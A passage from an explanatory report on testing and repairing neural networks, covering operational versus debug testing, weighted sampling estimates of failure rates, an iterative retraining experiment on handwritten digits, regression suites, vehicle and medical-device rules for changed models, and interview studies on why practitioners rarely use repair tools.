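which is 2.5% for the first round and 0.83% for the second, and never adds up to more than 5%. To claim a rate below 3 in 10,000 after a clean run, the developer then needs about 12,300 fresh inputs in the first round and 25,700 in the tenth. The extra cost per round is modest compared with the cost of labelling new inputs at all. Once the developer has recorded a sample's result, the next repair can use its failures.

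### When the testing tool finds nothing more

A developer can easily generate a million test inputs with a tool. If the repaired network passes all of them, its failure rate on inputs from that tool is probably below 3 in a million, but this does not bound its failure rate in use.

Suppose 4 of the 12 operational failures involve rain and the other 8 involve glare, dirt on the lens and unusual signs. A tool that generates only rain can lead to a repair that fixes all 4 rain failures, and will then find nothing, even though the other 8 remain. Retraining on the tool's own output makes this more likely, as it did for Wang and colleagues' networks, because it first corrects the failures that the tool is good at finding.

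When the first tool finds no more failures, testing the repaired network with a different tool that had no part in the repair can reveal failures the first one missed. If the second tool also finds nothing, the evidence is stronger, though both tools may miss the same kinds of input. The developer can also hold back some real failures and check whether a tool ever generates inputs like them. If it never does, finding no failures with that tool gives no information about failures of that kind.

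*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. Debug testing looks for as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them. Operational testing, an established practice in software reliability engineering, estimates how often a system will fail in its intended use. Debug testing results may not reflect accuracy in use, because the test inputs may be artificial or differ from those the system meets.

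### Estimating accuracy in use while finding failures

The simplest operational test is a random sample of real inputs, which people then label. It is inefficient for an accurate network, since nearly every labelled input turns out to be correct and gives a repair method nothing to work on. Guerriero and colleagues wanted one sample that would serve both purposes. Their method, DeepEST, favours inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong, for example because its confidence is low or because the input is unlike the training data, and then corrects the estimate for this preference. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight such sampling methods, five of them new. One of their estimates is

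failure rate = 1 ÷ (n × N) × sum over the sampled failures of (1 ÷ chance of selecting that input on each draw)

where n is the size of the sample and N the number of inputs it comes from.

Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 low-confidence inputs and on 9 of 9,000 high-confidence ones, an overall failure rate of 1.09%. A random sample of 200 would contain about two failures. If the developer draws half the sample from each group, it will contain about ten. Dividing ten by 200 would give a failure rate of 5%. The correction weights each group by its share of all inputs, so each low-confidence failure adds 0.1 percentage points and ten of them imply a rate of 1.0%, close to the true rate.

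A single failure in the high-confidence group would add 0.9 points to the estimate, nearly doubling it. The sampling works well only if the network's confidence predicts its errors well. Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of networks and datasets. Its estimates were about as precise as those of existing sampling methods, and it found 5 to 30 times as many failures with the same number of labels.

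Both papers describe developers who set a release criterion, such as a minimum accuracy, and correct or tune the network until it meets the criterion. *DeepSample* adds that the labelled sample used to estimate accuracy can also enlarge the training set for a new release. Each use is reasonable on its own, but the estimate is unbiased only for the network that existed when the developer drew the sample. After retraining on that sample, the developer needs another one to judge the release.

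Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, tried such a cycle. An automatic oracle monitors a network in operation. If the oracle's estimate of accuracy falls too far, people label a sample of recent inputs, estimate the accuracy from it, and add the sample to the training and verification data for the next version. The cycle then repeats with new inputs.

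The experiment used handwritten digits, with 1,000 new inputs in each of eight cycles. From the fourth cycle on, the researchers swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data, as if users had begun to write these digits differently. The first three columns of figures show the results with an oracle called DNN-OS.

| Cycle | Accuracy measured before release | Actual accuracy in use | Estimate from the labelled sample | Actual accuracy with the SelfChecker oracle |
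|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.860 | no sample | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.700 | 0.713 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.726 | 0.719 | 0.698 |
| 6 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.784 | 0.707 |
| 7 | 0.818 | 0.888 | no sample | 0.695 |

The accuracy estimated before release was off by 16 points as soon as conditions changed, while the estimates from fresh samples were within 1.3 points of the truth. After retraining on those samples, the network did better by the seventh cycle than at the start. SelfChecker, which uses a network's internal features to judge its answers, kept estimating an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.87. It never triggered sampling, so nobody retrained the network.

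DNN-OS had an advantage in this test. The researchers assumed that users wrote on three forms, one for the digits 1, 4 and 7, another for 2 and 5, and a third for the rest. The oracle could therefore flag a 7 on the form for 2 and 5, but it would probably have missed a 4 mistaken for a 7, since those digits share a form. People also labelled 500 of every 1,000 inputs whenever the oracle triggered sampling, which would be expensive in most real uses. The result is stronger evidence for sampling fresh inputs in each round than for letting an oracle decide when to sample.

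### Patches, regression suites and proofs

A repair can be a worthwhile stopgap without supporting a safety claim. Sohn and colleagues present Arachne as a complement to training for urgent cases, when collecting and curating new data would take too long. If the network in the example processes 10,000 inputs a day and retraining takes 30 days, the repair prevents about 66 of 360 failures in that time. It is more useful if the failures it removes are dangerous and those it adds are harmless. To justify the stopgap, the developer needs to show only that it reduces a particular harm for a limited time, which is much easier to test than general safety. The risk is that the developer never retrains the network and keeps using the repaired one.

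A regression suite, a stored set of inputs that the developer runs after every change, can detect damage that a repair causes. If a repair breaks 5 in 10,000 inputs, a suite of 1,000 previously correct cases has about a 39% chance of containing at least one of them, and a suite of 10,000 has a 99% chance. These figures hold only if the repair method had no access to the suite. A suite also becomes less informative as developers correct the failures it reveals, so they need to add new cases from operation.

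A proof that covers a whole region of inputs avoids the sampling problem inside that region, but it applies only to the weights that were verified. After a repair changes the weights, the developer has to rerun the verification or show that the change cannot affect the network's behavior in that region.

### What rules ask for after a model changes

Under the main standards and guidance documents, a changed model needs new evidence, but much of the detail is left to the developer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Repairing the failures that tests find reduces the known hazardous scenarios. The standard also calls for evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and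 it sends developers back through the analysis and testing after a functional modification. Rerunning only the old failures would address only the known scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard. It calls for an assurance argument, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. The assurance work continues during operation, when monitoring can show that the evidence no longer holds. Neither document specifies how many fresh test inputs a repaired network needs, so a calculation like the one above would be part of the developer's own argument.

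A significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers can plan some changes in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the FDA says the protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates.

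This arrangement deals with part of the reuse problem, because the maker has to set acceptance criteria before seeing how the modified model performs. It suits planned retraining on new data from similar patients better than an urgent patch for an unexpected failure, which may fall outside the authorised changes. The guidance consists of recommendations, and the strength of a plan depends on the test data the maker commits to using.

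### Why developers rarely use repair tools

Studies differ on why practitioners have not adopted testing and repair tools. You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, interviewed 22 developers from various fields. According to the later comparison of 16 methods, which shares several authors with the interview study, repair methods had not reached industry because practitioners lacked confidence in the results and feared that the methods raised accuracy at the expense of robustness, fairness and compatibility with the previous version. The results they doubted came from different datasets and sometimes from flawed test procedures, and the comparison's own findings support both concerns.

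In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to decide whether to deploy a hypothetical computer-vision model or deal with its failures first. All worked in industry or public organisations and had at least three years of experience. Most did not know the research on debugging such models, and participants often missed faults in the model. They judged subjectively when a model was ready, with no common standard. Balayn and colleagues note that research papers offer many measures of failure but little advice on which one to use or what value is good enough.

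Some practitioners doubt that a single tool could test, debug and repair a network. When Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked about such tools in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, one interviewee found the idea appealing but thought they would be "hard to maintain as datasets and domains evolve". Another said that the more a tool does, the more assumptions it depends on, and the sooner one of them fails. Interviewees preferred separate tools that people could adapt and combine. Several problems they described began in the data, such as inputs in the wrong format, and changing the weights would not fix these properly.

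One interviewee had also carried out a small test-then-fix cycle by hand. A model was especially poor at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so the interviewee found more datasets with many such names and retrained it. The study is preliminary. Zohra and Johnson interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. They asked about the participants' own work and did not have them try a repair tool, so the answers show what these researchers expect from such tools more than how well the tools would work for them.
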